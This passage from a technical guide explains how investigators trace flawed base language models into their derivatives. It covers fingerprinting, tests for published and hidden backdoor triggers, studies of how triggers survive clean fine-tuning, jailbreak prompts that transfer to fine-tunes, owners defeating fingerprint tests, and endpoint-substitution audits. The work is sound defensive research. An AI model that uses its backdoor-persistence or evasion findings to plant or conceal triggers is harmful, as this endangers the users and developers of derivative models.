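The answer depends on how common derivatives are among the models tested. If they make up a share π of the collection, and the test finds a share t of them at a false positive rate f, the share of flags that are right is

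πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

| True derivatives among 100,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88 | 999 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 878 | 990 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 8,780 | 900 | 91% |

Narrowing the list of models before testing them makes a larger share of the flags correct. If the records show which models share the base's structure, and one in ten of those is a derivative, about nine in ten flags will be correct.

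A second test helps even more, provided its errors are independent of the first one's. Next-word agreement with plain prompts identified 81.6% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. Applied to the 1,868 flagged models, it would keep 716 of the 878 derivatives and about 10 of the 990 false alarms, so nearly 99% of the remaining flags would be correct.

Requiring both tests to agree raises the number of missed derivatives from 122 to 284. If the flaw is a hidden trigger that could do serious harm, it would be better to write privately to the owners of all 1,868 models and use the second test only for decisions about publishing names.

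The gain also shrinks quickly if the two tests make the same mistakes. Both measure behaviour, so both could wrongly flag a model that learned from the same text as the base. If the second test repeated one in five of the first test's 990 false alarms, 198 would remain and 78% of flags would be correct. If it repeated all of them, 42% would be correct, a lower share than after the first test alone.

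Comparing weights is a better second test because shared training data rarely distorts the result, and for models on a public hub it is usually a better first test too. Running Stemma on 100,000 models at 38 seconds each would take 44 days on one graphics processor, not counting the time to download and load them. The sampling tool modelDNA is slower per model but doesn't need a graphics processor or the full file. Black-box tests are most useful for hosted models and for files that the weight tools can't read.

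### Where query tests fail

The operator of a hosted model often adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before each user's message. Zhang and colleagues tested seven chat models in 11 alternative set-ups, including role-play instructions, requests to reason step by step, added reference passages and different degrees of randomness. Stemma's AUC was 0.995, and it found 93.5% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. Both figures are better than those in the main experiment, presumably because the suspect models were the original chat models rather than later fine-tunes.

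None of those set-ups included an instruction to stay on one subject. A bank's chatbot might refuse an exam question about anatomy, and Stemma counts an answer it can't parse as a mismatch. If the chatbot refused half of the questions, its score couldn't exceed 0.5 even if its weights were identical to the base's. An investigator should record refusals separately and treat a low score with many refusals as inconclusive.

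Query limits can slow a test down or rule it out. At 200 queries a day, 3,000 unfinished sentences would take 15 days. Nikolić and colleagues reduced the number by generating 64 candidates for each sentence and keeping the one on which the known models' answers differed most. With 500 such sentences, they got about the same accuracy as with 3,000 ordinary ones. Stemma needs only 160 answers, but it first tries six prompt formats on 100 other questions, which could add 600 queries per suspect. Queries can also be expensive, and Nikolić and colleagues mention a reasoning model for which a single one could cost more than a dollar.

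**Shared training data** is the main cause of false matches. If Finch, the independent model from the first section, had trained on much more of Heron's training text than just the poisoned pages, it could make many of the same unusual mistakes. Stemma's filter removes mistakes that its background model also makes, but Zhang and colleagues used only one background model by default. Pooling three raised the detection rate slightly, from 87.8% to 89.8%. Choosing background models trained on data similar to the base model's would probably help more, because they are likely to share its mistakes.

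A model distilled from Heron may copy its mistakes and so match it without inheriting any of its weights. Neither benchmark measures how often this would happen. The models that Zhang and colleagues label "distillation" are base models fine-tuned on another model's answers, like DeepSeek's R1-Distill series. The distilled models in LeaFBench appear to be the same kind, because weight comparisons matched them to their bases without error. Four black-box methods barely beat chance on the LeaFBench models, with AUCs from 0.515 to 0.567, so learning from a teacher can evidently hide a model's real base from such tests.

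A match caused by distillation is still worth following up, because a student model can inherit its teacher's flaws, but it would be wrong to tell the owner that the model contains Heron's weights.

### Owners who evade the test

All these error rates assume that nobody has tried to defeat the test. The studies by Nikolić and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues both exclude owners who try to. Shao and colleagues report that Nasery and colleagues (2025) found that owners who adapt their models can get past existing black-box tests with little loss of usefulness.

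Simple disguises are less effective. In one experiment, ZeroPrint used a small model to reword each query before it reached the suspect. In another, it added random noise to the suspect's choice of words. In both, the disguised model's fingerprint had a similarity of at least 0.865 to the undisguised model's. The paper tested only two models and doesn't report how similar unrelated models were under the same conditions.

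Most developers with an undeclared derivative probably left a field blank and have nothing to hide, so the published error rates are a fair guide for them, but not for a company that has publicly claimed to have trained its model from scratch. A low score shouldn't clear such a model. The investigator can write new questions and keep them private, which makes the test harder to prepare for, but comparing the weights would give much stronger evidence. A company that won't publish its weights could let an independent examiner compare them on the company's machines. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that a high score should not be the sole basis for naming a model's origin or taking action against its owner.

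## Testing a derivative for the flaw itself

A match in records, weights or answers shows that a model probably descends from the flawed base, but not that it still has the flaw. In experiments with hidden triggers, after further training on clean data, some models still failed on every input containing the trigger, while others failed on none. An investigator therefore has to test the derivative on inputs that bring out the flaw. Evidence of descent helps the investigator choose which of the millions of models to test.

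### A test with two controls

Suppose Heron's developer publishes the phrase that makes the April weights write insecure code. The investigator wants to know whether Heron-Chat, Heron-Law and Osprey still respond to it.

1. Define a failure so precisely that two people would count the same answers. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, counted an answer only if it contained one particular command, which a program can look for without running it. "Insecure code" is vaguer, so the investigator has to pick one scanner or reviewer and use it for every model.
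2. Write many different requests that contain the phrase, in varied positions, and a copy of each without it.
3. Run them on the flawed base. This is the positive control. If it rarely fails, the test can't detect the flaw, and a clean result for a derivative means nothing.
4. Run them on a model without the flaw, such as the corrected June weights. This negative control shows how often a sound model fails by accident.
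5. Run them on the derivative, with its own chat template and normal settings.
6. Compare the results using a threshold chosen before the first run.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Model | Insecure answers with the phrase | Insecure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Heron, April weights | 276 of 300 | 6 of 300 |
| Heron, June weights | 5 of 300 | 6 of 300 |
| Heron-Chat | 213 of 300 | 7 of 300 |
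| Osprey | 24 of 300 | 6 of 300 |
| Heron-Law | 4 of 300 | 5 of 300 |

Heron-Chat plainly has the flaw. Osprey's failure rate of 8% is much lower than Heron-Chat's but well above the 1.7% for the June weights. The z-test used earlier for next-word agreement gives z = 3.6, and chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a thousand. Heron-Law did no worse than the June weights.

The last column helps readers avoid a different mistake, which is blaming the trigger for insecure code it didn't cause. A derivative that wrote insecure code in 8% of its answers with or without the phrase would be worse at programming than Heron, but the trigger would have no effect on that rate.

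As with tests of descent, the threshold should be stricter when the investigator tests many models, because false alarms add up.

Accidental failures can be much more common than in this example. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) tested a trigger that made a model assign news articles to a category of the attacker's choice. A clean model chose that category on 25% of the triggered inputs because there were only four categories. Compared with that 25% rate, a derivative's failure rate of 31% on 300 inputs is still just within the range of chance (p = 0.051). With 1,000 inputs and the same percentages, p falls to about 0.001.

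The positive control can also mislead. Hu and colleagues found that their flawed models rarely misbehaved straight after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, because they hadn't yet learned the chat format the test used. The flaw appeared after clean fine-tuning taught them that format. A flawed pretrained base can therefore pass a test that its own chat derivatives fail. In that case, a better positive control is a chat model that the investigator makes from the flawed base, with a matching one from the corrected base as the negative control.

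### What a clean result proves

If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

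After 300 trials with no failures, the bound is therefore near 1%. That may not be low enough, because if a trigger works 1% of the time, someone who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success.

The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, a coding agent with three billion weights failed, after clean training, on none of 100 inputs that had the trigger at the first possible place in the session. The formula gives a failure rate of at most 3%. The same model failed on 7 of 100 inputs that had the trigger at random places.

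Repeated answers to the same request are not independent trials. An investigator who takes ten answers to each of 30 requests has 300 answers, but if every request either always fails or never does, they count as only 30 trials and the bound is 9.5%. A common correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per request and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same request. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 answers count as about 55 trials, and the bound is about 5%. If the model runs without randomness, repeating a request adds no information.

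New requests are usually a better use of the budget than repeated ones. Repeating a request is useful when the flaw appears only occasionally in response to it, or when the investigator needs to know what a persistent user could get out of the model.

If the flaw is one fixed response and the investigator has the weights, they can calculate the probability of that response to each triggered input instead of waiting for it to appear in a sample. This takes one calculation per input, whereas sampling would take about 30,000 trials to find a response with a probability of one in 10,000 at 95% confidence. If the probability is much higher in the derivative than in the negative control, the flaw is still there in a weak form. The calculation misses reworded versions of the response, so some sampling is still necessary.

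### How often triggers survive clean training

In most controlled experiments on inheritance, researchers plant the trigger themselves. They train it into a model, train the model further on clean data as an unsuspecting developer would, and count how many inputs containing the trigger still produce the planted behavior.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools or browsing the web. Their trigger made the agent leak a user's data. The researchers fine-tuned the flawed tool-using models on up to 5,000 clean examples, and the web agents on a clean version of the data that had originally carried the trigger.

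*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* describes a similar leak in coding agents. The agents went through clean fine-tuning on 5,000 successful coding sessions, then reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for its results.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) compared simple triggers with P-Trojan, a kind designed to last. They used small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights that judge whether a text is positive or negative, and retrained them on clean examples of that task, then on mathematics and programming. Wen and colleagues planted a trigger that made a model reveal its operator's instructions, then fine-tuned the model to sort news, an unrelated task.

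| Experiment | Triggered inputs that still worked |
|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, web agents | 100% |
| Cui and colleagues, P-Trojan, after both rounds | 99–100% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, tool-using agents | Above 90% |
| Wen and colleagues | About 40% |
| *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, three model sizes | 7%, 8% and 20% |
| Cui and colleagues, simple trigger, after the first round | 0%, 4% and 70% |

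The highest figures probably overstate what an investigator will find. Boisvert and colleagues started from models trained on data in which a quarter or half of the examples contained the trigger, and tested the tool-using agents on only 25 tasks, three times each. In the coding agents, the rate fell from 100% in all three models to between 7% and 20%, which is still well above zero.

Hu and colleagues' experiment is the closest to the Heron case, because the flaw came from text an outsider could have put on the web. They pretrained models of three sizes from scratch on text containing 0.1% poisoned documents, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, and the other was a rare string of symbols. They gave each finished model about 1,000 prompts for each trigger, took 32 answers to every prompt,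 and counted a prompt if any of its answers contained the planted command.

| Weights | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Models that the researchers pretrained without the poison never produced the command, with or without the trigger. A single confirmed case of a derivative producing it would therefore be strong evidence that the derivative inherited this flaw.

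These percentages aren't comparable with the single-answer rates in the earlier table. If every answer has the same chance q of failing, at least one of 32 answers fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)³². For the file path, a probability of 92.7% gives a q of 7.9%. If some prompts are riskier than others, the average single-answer rate must be higher, so it lies between 7.9% and 92.7%. For the rare string, the range is 0.35% to 10.5%. At a rate of 0.35%, a test with one answer to each of 300 prompts would find no failures about 35% of the time.

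### Why the rates differ so much

A stronger flaw in the base model tends to survive fine-tuning better. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* compares variants of one flawed model that differed in how much probability they gave the planted response. After the same clean fine-tuning, the trigger still worked on 23% of inputs in the weakest variants and on up to 95% in the strongest.

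The base model's failure rate doesn't show how well the flaw will survive further training. In the smallest model that Cui and colleagues tested, a simple trigger and a P-Trojan trigger both worked every time before training on clean data. Afterwards, the simple trigger worked on 70% of inputs and the P-Trojan trigger on 100%. A base model that fails every time as a positive control is therefore weak evidence of how many derivatives will fail.

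More clean training usually weakens a trigger, but none of these experiments establishes a safe amount. In the tool-using agents of Boisvert and colleagues, the trigger rate stayed above 90% after 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples. In the seven-billion-parameter coding agent, the rate fluctuated but fell further with extra fine-tuning, without reaching zero.

Later training that resembles the original training can either weaken a trigger or help preserve it. Clean examples of the original task nearly erased the simple trigger in two of the three models that Cui and colleagues used. But the P-Trojan trigger was weakened when later training left that task out. In one model, its survival was 67% when the second round contained only mathematics and programming, and 100% when it also included some of the original examples. Survival seems to depend on whether the weight changes that improve the new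 task also support the trigger. The coding-agent experiments measured this directly, and triggers survived better where the two were compatible. An investigator can't work that out from a model card, so a description such as "fine-tuned on clean medical text" is no reason to skip the test.

Reinforcement learning leaves most triggers intact. In the coding agents, it changed the rate by no more than two percentage points in the main test. Boisvert and colleagues ran three rounds of it on a poisoned agent. The rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%, while the agent's success at ordinary tasks rose by about ten points. They explain that rewarding an agent for finishing the task doesn't discourage a behaviour that never appears during training. Hu and colleagues also saw little change at this stage in their largest model.

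Model size does not consistently predict whether the flaw survives. Survival rose with size in the pretraining experiment, fell with size for simple triggers in the small models, and showed no pattern in the coding agents.

A weakened trigger can also recover. In one of Cui and colleagues' models, clean training cut a trigger's success rate from 100% to 4%, but the later round of training on mathematics, programming and some of the original examples brought it back to 17%. A derivative that nearly passes may therefore have derivatives that clearly fail, so each one needs its own test. Merges also need their own tests, because a trigger's survival varies widely with the other models in the merge.

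### Gaps in safety training

Some disclosures concern prompts that get past a base model's safeguards. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that such prompts transfer better to the base's own fine-tunes than to unrelated models. They made five fine-tunes of each of eight chat models. With a standard method of finding prompts, between 9.4% and 39.6% of the prompts tried worked on both the base and its fine-tunes, depending on the base. Some of the prompts tried failed on the base, so the transfer rate among prompts that worked on the base was higher.

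The fine-tunes refused almost all plainly worded harmful requests, so they would have passed a general safety benchmark. Only the prompts that had worked against the base model exposed the inherited weakness.

If the derivative fails on those prompts, it has the flaw. Passing them is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because slightly different wording may still trigger the flaw. When Tan and colleagues searched for prompts on each fine-tune directly, their success rates were between 29.6% and 70.2%. The investigator should therefore add new prompts of the same general kind and run all the prompts on the corrected base as well. An AI judge or a person usually has to assess harmfulness, and the controls show how often that judge is wrong.

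### Biases and faulty tokens

A bias can arise without anyone planting it, and it rarely shows as a clear failure on one input. The test therefore compares the model's average answers to two versions of a question. In a typical item, one version is neutral and the other contains something that should not affect the answer. For instance, a question about how much of a budget to allocate may first mention the figure 74%. The score is the difference between the two averages, scaled to run from −1 to 1.

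Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 such biases. They fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of two datasets, using three random seeds per combination. Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data, and other developers' fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. The grouping was loose, however. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping by base scored 0.104 and grouping by data scored 0.028.

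Some biases were near zero with one random seed and much larger with another, so a test result for one fine-tune doesn't carry over to another fine-tune of the same base, even if both makers followed the same recipe. The base may also appear sound when its fine-tune is biased. On one test of whether a model judges an argument by how believable its conclusion is, the pretrained OLMo-7B scored 0.00 and its fine-tune scored 0.53.

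In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models, which score other models' answers during training. All ten were made from Llama or Gemma. The researchers had them rate single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher ratings to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based ones to words about love and friendship. The difference was medium-sized and appeared even when the researchers trained both kinds on identical data. It was already present in the pretrained models.

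Both studies show that a base model has lasting effects on its derivatives, but neither gives a survival rate for a particular flaw to compare with the figures for triggers.

A faulty token is an entry in a model's vocabulary that makes the model behave erratically, for example because the entry hardly occurred in training. According to *Inherited Weights* (2026), the tokenizer is set together with the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token inside the model, and changing it means retraining the model's input layer. Few makers of derivatives would do that, so most derivatives probably keep the base's tokenizer. If the derivative's tokenizer file is the same as the base's, the investigator should expect the fault and can confirm it in minutes by entering the affected tokens. Further training may have repaired the embeddings, so a matching file alone doesn't prove that the derivative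 still misbehaves.

### A trigger nobody has published

The hardest case is a base model that an attacker has poisoned with a trigger only they know. For example, the developer may have found tampered training data without working out what it does. The investigator then has no inputs that reproduce the flaw and no positive control.

Ordinary testing is close to useless for finding a flaw that appears only with a trigger. Without the trigger, the models that Hu and colleagues poisoned produced the planted command in at most 0.06% of answers. They also did as well as clean models on general benchmarks, averaging 58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size. If one test input in a million contained the trigger, and the trigger worked 90% of the time, a test with 10,000 inputs would have a 0.9% chance of exposing the flaw.

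Searching for suspicious phrases may not help either. The file paths in the pretraining experiment look normal and turn up mainly on computers at the attacker's target company, so a test anywhere else would probably never include one. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the trigger is the length of the input, not its wording. In one demonstration, a model leaked 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and 75% of those with 700 or more. Most test prompts are short, so an investigator should include some long sessions, though this covers only one of many possible triggers.

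Automatic detectors have not solved this problem. Boisvert and colleagues tried one that looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights. It flagged all the malicious tasks, but also 97% of the harmless tool-use tasks and every harmless web task, so its flags barely distinguish malicious tasks from harmless ones. They attribute this to a mismatch between the calibration data and the test tasks. Better calibration might help, but the web calibration data came from the same environment as the test, and the false-alarm rate there was even higher.

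Cui and colleagues had more success with a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It flagged 99% of triggered inputs, but also 10% of clean ones. It can detect a trigger only when someone sends one, so it is a tool for monitoring a model in use. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, the detector will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

The training data are a more promising place to look, if the developer still has them. In the pretraining experiment, the poisoned documents all paired the trigger with the same command. A developer who found a few such documents could search the rest of the data for that command and might recover the trigger. The investigator could then run the ordinary test with two controls.

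For now, descent is the best available evidence that a derivative has the flaw. Every model derived from a poisoned revision should count as suspect, even if it behaves well. Clean fine-tuning shouldn't count as a repair, because many triggers survive it. The safe course for a developer is to rebuild the derivative from a clean revision.

### The decisive test for each flaw

| Flaw | Decisive test | Meaning of a clean result |
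|---|---|---|
| Published trigger | Triggered inputs on the derivative and both controls | The failure rate is below the bound for inputs of that kind |
| Unpublished trigger | None on behaviour; confirm descent from the poisoned revision | Almost nothing |
| Gap in safety training | The disclosed prompts and new ones of the same kind | The known prompts no longer work; others may |
| Bias or false belief | Paired questions, averaged over many items and compared with the corrected base | Any remaining bias is smaller than the test can measure |
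| Faulty token | Enter the token in varied sentences | The fault is gone or rare for that token |
| Reproduction of private text | Give the opening of each passage and see whether the model continues it; use passages from outside the training data as a control | The model doesn't repeat those passages from those openings |
| Use of data without permission | Proof of descent | Not applicable, since behaviour is irrelevant |
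| Malicious code or a backdoor in the model's structure | Inspect the files and the loading code | The inspected copy is free of the known code or structure; other copies may not be |

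## Derivatives that never appear on a public hub

The searches described so far all start with a model that the investigator can find on a hub or already suspects. Many derivatives have no public page. They fall into three groups, which differ in how much an outsider can see.

- **In-house models.** An organisation fine-tunes a base for its own staff and runs the result on its own machines. Outsiders normally see nothing unless the organisation talks about it.
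- **Served models.** A company sells access to its derivative through a website, an editor or an API. Outsiders see a product name and the model's answers, and the company may not name the base.
- **Embedded models.** A developer ships the weights inside a phone app, a device or a container image, which is a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Anyone who has the product can often get at the file, but first has to know that it contains a model.

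### Composer 2

The best-documented case of a served derivative with an unnamed base is Composer 2, a programming model that the code-editor company Cursor released on 19 March 2026. According to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), the launch post gave prices and benchmark scores but did not name the base model. In the post, Cursor credited the improvement to its first "continued pretraining run", which implies that it started from an earlier model.

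VentureBeat reported that a user called Fynn found the name within hours. Fynn sent Cursor's requests through a proxy, a program that relays network traffic and lets its owner read it. One request contained the model identifier `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. Anysphere makes Cursor, and Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning, and "0317" may be a date two days before the launch. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

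Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed that Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5. Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". On 20 March Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's hosted training and inference platform, under an "authorized commercial partnership".

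The accounts differ on the base's share of the model and on how it was discovered. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the share as a quarter of the pretraining, while VentureBeat and eWEEK both report Robinson's figure as a share of all compute. The Decoder credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model, but VentureBeat's account is much more specific. If Kimi employees did have to investigate, at least some people at the base's developer didn't know about the derivative when it came out.

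Moonshot's training accounted for a quarter of the compute, so Cursor's used about three times as much. That ratio doesn't measure how much the weights changed, and it can't show whether a flaw in Kimi K2.5 would remain. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that Cursor first continued the pretraining on a large collection of mostly code, then did a short round of fine-tuning, and finally used reinforcement learning that updated all the weights. Fynn's summary, "just Kimi K2.5 with RL", was right about the parent but missed the continued pretraining. The identifier didn't mention that stage or the revision of Kimi K2.5.

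This would be enough for someone tracing a flaw in Kimi K2.5 to suspect that Composer 2 inherited it and to test for it. Reinforcement learning left most triggers in place in the previous section's experiments, but none of those experiments involved further pretraining on anything like this scale.

A later version of Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), still didn't contain the word "Kimi", the name of the base model. The word does appear in the technical report, which the post linked to, and in Rush's blog post, *A technical report on Composer 2*. A keyword search of launch announcements would have missed the model even after the company had admitted its origin.

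The base model behind a product can also change between versions. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 also starts from Kimi K2.5, but Cursor is now training new models from scratch. An investigator should therefore record the version as well as the product name.

A leaked name revealed this ancestry, so no statistical test was needed. Fireworks already knew it. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, staff from both companies describe building Composer together by training an open-source base on Fireworks' infrastructure. If Moonshot had disclosed a flaw in Kimi K2.5 on launch day, Fireworks could have told Cursor at once, while an outsider would have needed both Fynn's skill and Cursor's mistake in exposing the name to learn that Composer was affected.

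### Other cases from 2025 and 2026

Manus, an AI agent from the startup Monica, became known in March 2025 for carrying out long tasks on its own. The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025) reports that a user asked Manus for the code in its sandbox, the isolated computer in which the agent works. The code indicated that Manus used Claude Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic, with 29 tools. Manus's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, then said that the product ran on Claude and fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Fortune (2025). Alibaba confirmed a partnership with Manus, according to TechNode (2025).

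The leak exposed the closed model, but the derivatives became known only because Ji mentioned them. "Fine-tuned Qwen" could mean any of dozens of releases, so someone tracing a flaw in one of them would still have to ask Manus which it used. Manus also divides its work among several models, so a test query may not reach the derivative.

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, has disclosed less about the origin of its Fin Apex model. The Letter Two's *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (2026) describes the base as an "undisclosed open-weights foundation", which Intercom trained further on its own data. Intercom now sells access to Fin Apex through an API, so other companies can build customer-service agents on it. If a flaw were found in a popular open-weight model, those companies would have to ask Intercom whether it affected them.

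Other companies name the base model when they launch a derivative. Harvey, a legal AI company, released a model called Tenet in August 2026 and said the model was based on Kimi K3, according to *OpenAI亲儿子反水，认中国模型做「赛博义父」* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. An investigator could find Tenet by searching the news, but not by following `base_model` links.

These cases can't show how common undisclosed base models are, because they are only the ones that reached the press. A company that never named its base model and never leaked an identifier would not be among them.

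### Testing whether an endpoint serves the stated model

The operator of a hosted model sometimes names its base model, but the name may be wrong. Suppose a host says it has replaced the April weights of Heron, an invented base model, with the corrected June weights. An investigator who can run both releases can test this claim by comparing the host's answers with those from each release.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of observations could have come from the same source. Unlike the black-box tests described earlier, which look for signs that two models are related, this one checks for an exact match.

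1. Choose about 25 prompts, such as the openings of Wikipedia paragraphs.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the endpoint and ten from a reference copy of the stated model, with the same randomness setting. That makes 250 answers from each.
3. Measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token.
4. Compute the average similarity within the reference answers (a), within the endpoint's answers (b), and between the two sets (c). The test statistic is a + b − 2c, an estimate of a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
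5. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recompute the statistic. If the real value is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the endpoint isn't serving the reference model as specified.

If both sets come from the same source, a, b and c are equal on average and the statistic is near zero. If a is 12, b is 16 and c is 11, the statistic is 12 + 16 − 22 = 6, and the shuffles show whether chance could produce a value that large.

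With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked copies of five models. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference, so nearly a quarter of altered endpoints would go undetected. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit copies from 32-bit originals. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

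Telling two releases of one model apart is harder than detecting a swap between families. When Gao and colleagues compared answers character by character, as an outsider usually must, their test detected every swap between different families but detected a swap between Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B only 76% of the time. A small repair to Heron might change the answers even less, so the investigator should collect more answers and compare the endpoint with both releases. If the endpoint's answers differ from those of the June weights but not from those of the April weights, the host has probably not switched to the June weights.

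The reference can also be the endpoint's own earlier answers. An investigator who saves a few hundred answers on the day of a disclosure can later check whether the hosted model has changed, even without knowing which model it is.

#### What a mismatch means

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies. They used a stricter threshold and accepted a match with either the 32-bit or the 16-bit weights. Eleven endpoints still failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed anything that would change the answers. (Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

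The eleven endpoints that failed may still have served the right model, since quantization, watermarking or a faulty sampling setting could each explain a failure. The size of the difference doesn't show whether the model was wrong, because Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. In a flaw search, a mismatch never rules out an endpoint, because a quantized copy or fine-tune of a flawed base fails the test but probably still has the flaw.

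*API-TAIL* (2026) makes the related criticism that comparing an endpoint with a single reference set-up mistakes legitimate choices about how to run a model for model substitution. It requires a test to flag each honest endpoint in its evaluation at most 10% of the time, and to meet that limit in at least 16 of 20 repetitions with new calibration samples.

Models that work as agents may be even harder to check by the text they write. *AgentProv* (2026) argues that text-based tests can wrongly accuse honest providers of such models, so it instead compares which tools the models pick in a set of prepared situations. This method detected the difference in all 630 pairs of models tested, but that result measures only how often it catches a substitute.

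An endpoint may also serve the stated model on some requests and a cheaper one on others, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. Suppose a share ε of requests goes to another model R and the rest to the stated model P. Because MMD is a squared distance between averages,

MMD(P, endpoint) = ε² · MMD(P, R)

At ε = 0.1, the signal is a hundredth of what it would be for a complete swap. The signal from a direct test for the flaw shrinks much less. If R fails on 90% of triggered inputs and P never does, the endpoint fails on 9% of them, or about 27 of 300. Someone who knows the trigger should therefore use their queries to test for it rather than to check the endpoint's identity.

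Passing Model Equality Testing is also weak evidence that a service provides the model it advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. One reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers that differed from the official model's on two sets of exam questions. According to the paper, a pass does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the answers sampled.

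#### Recognising a known configuration

*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) aims to tell model instances apart, even ones that differ only in system prompt, randomness setting or precision. An investigator who has tested one instance for the flaw could then recognise that instance elsewhere without repeating the test.

FLIPS prompts a model to write a random sequence of two symbols or words, such as "car" and "sun". Language models do this poorly, and each instance tends to deviate from randomness in its own way. The method computes 57 statistics for each sequence, including 31 from a standard set of randomness tests, and passes them to a classifier. Building the reference collection took about 300 queries per instance.

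The researchers tested it on 237 instances of 25 open-weight models. With 32 queries, it identified the right instance 77% of the time, compared with at most 33% for a version of LLMmap they had adapted to the task. Accuracy was 60% with eight queries and 83% with 64. For models whose safety refusals had been removed, it was right 75% of the time, which is useful because methods built to recognise a family tend to confuse such models with the original.

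FLIPS is much less useful for finding a private derivative, because the derivative won't be in the collection. When the researchers left out a tenth of the instances, the method flagged 41% of the samples from missing instances as unknown, and only 23% of its flags were right. At those rates, if 96 of every 1,000 samples came from missing instances, it would correctly flag 39 of them, attribute the other 57 to known instances, and wrongly flag about 133 samples from known instances. The missing instances were mostly familiar models with a different setting, so the figures are weak evidence of how it would treat a new fine-tune.

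### Models in apps, containers and open servers

Embedded models are easier to examine because the weights are in the product. An Android app, for instance, is a compressed archive that anyone can unpack. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) analysed 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found that 41% of those running machine learning on the phone left their models unprotected. The researchers also extracted models from 66% of the protected apps they tried, using simple techniques that inspect an app while it runs. If that rate held for all protected apps, outsiders could obtain models from about 80% of the apps that run machine learning on the phone.

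Many of those models are derivatives. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of On-device Models*, found that Android app developers commonly fine-tuned pretrained models from the internet. Both studies predate language models on phones, so their figures indicate how easily an investigator can extract a model but not how many apps contain one today.

After extracting the model file, the investigator can compare its weights with those of the flawed base, though they may first have to convert them from a phone format. Some apps may download the model after installation, in which case the archive contains only an address or a name.

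Container images can also contain derivatives. An investigator can list the files in a public image and compare their hashes with those of the files in the flawed release. This finds only exact copies, so identifying fine-tuned or converted copies requires comparing weights. The investigator can't see images in a company's private registry or the company's in-house models.

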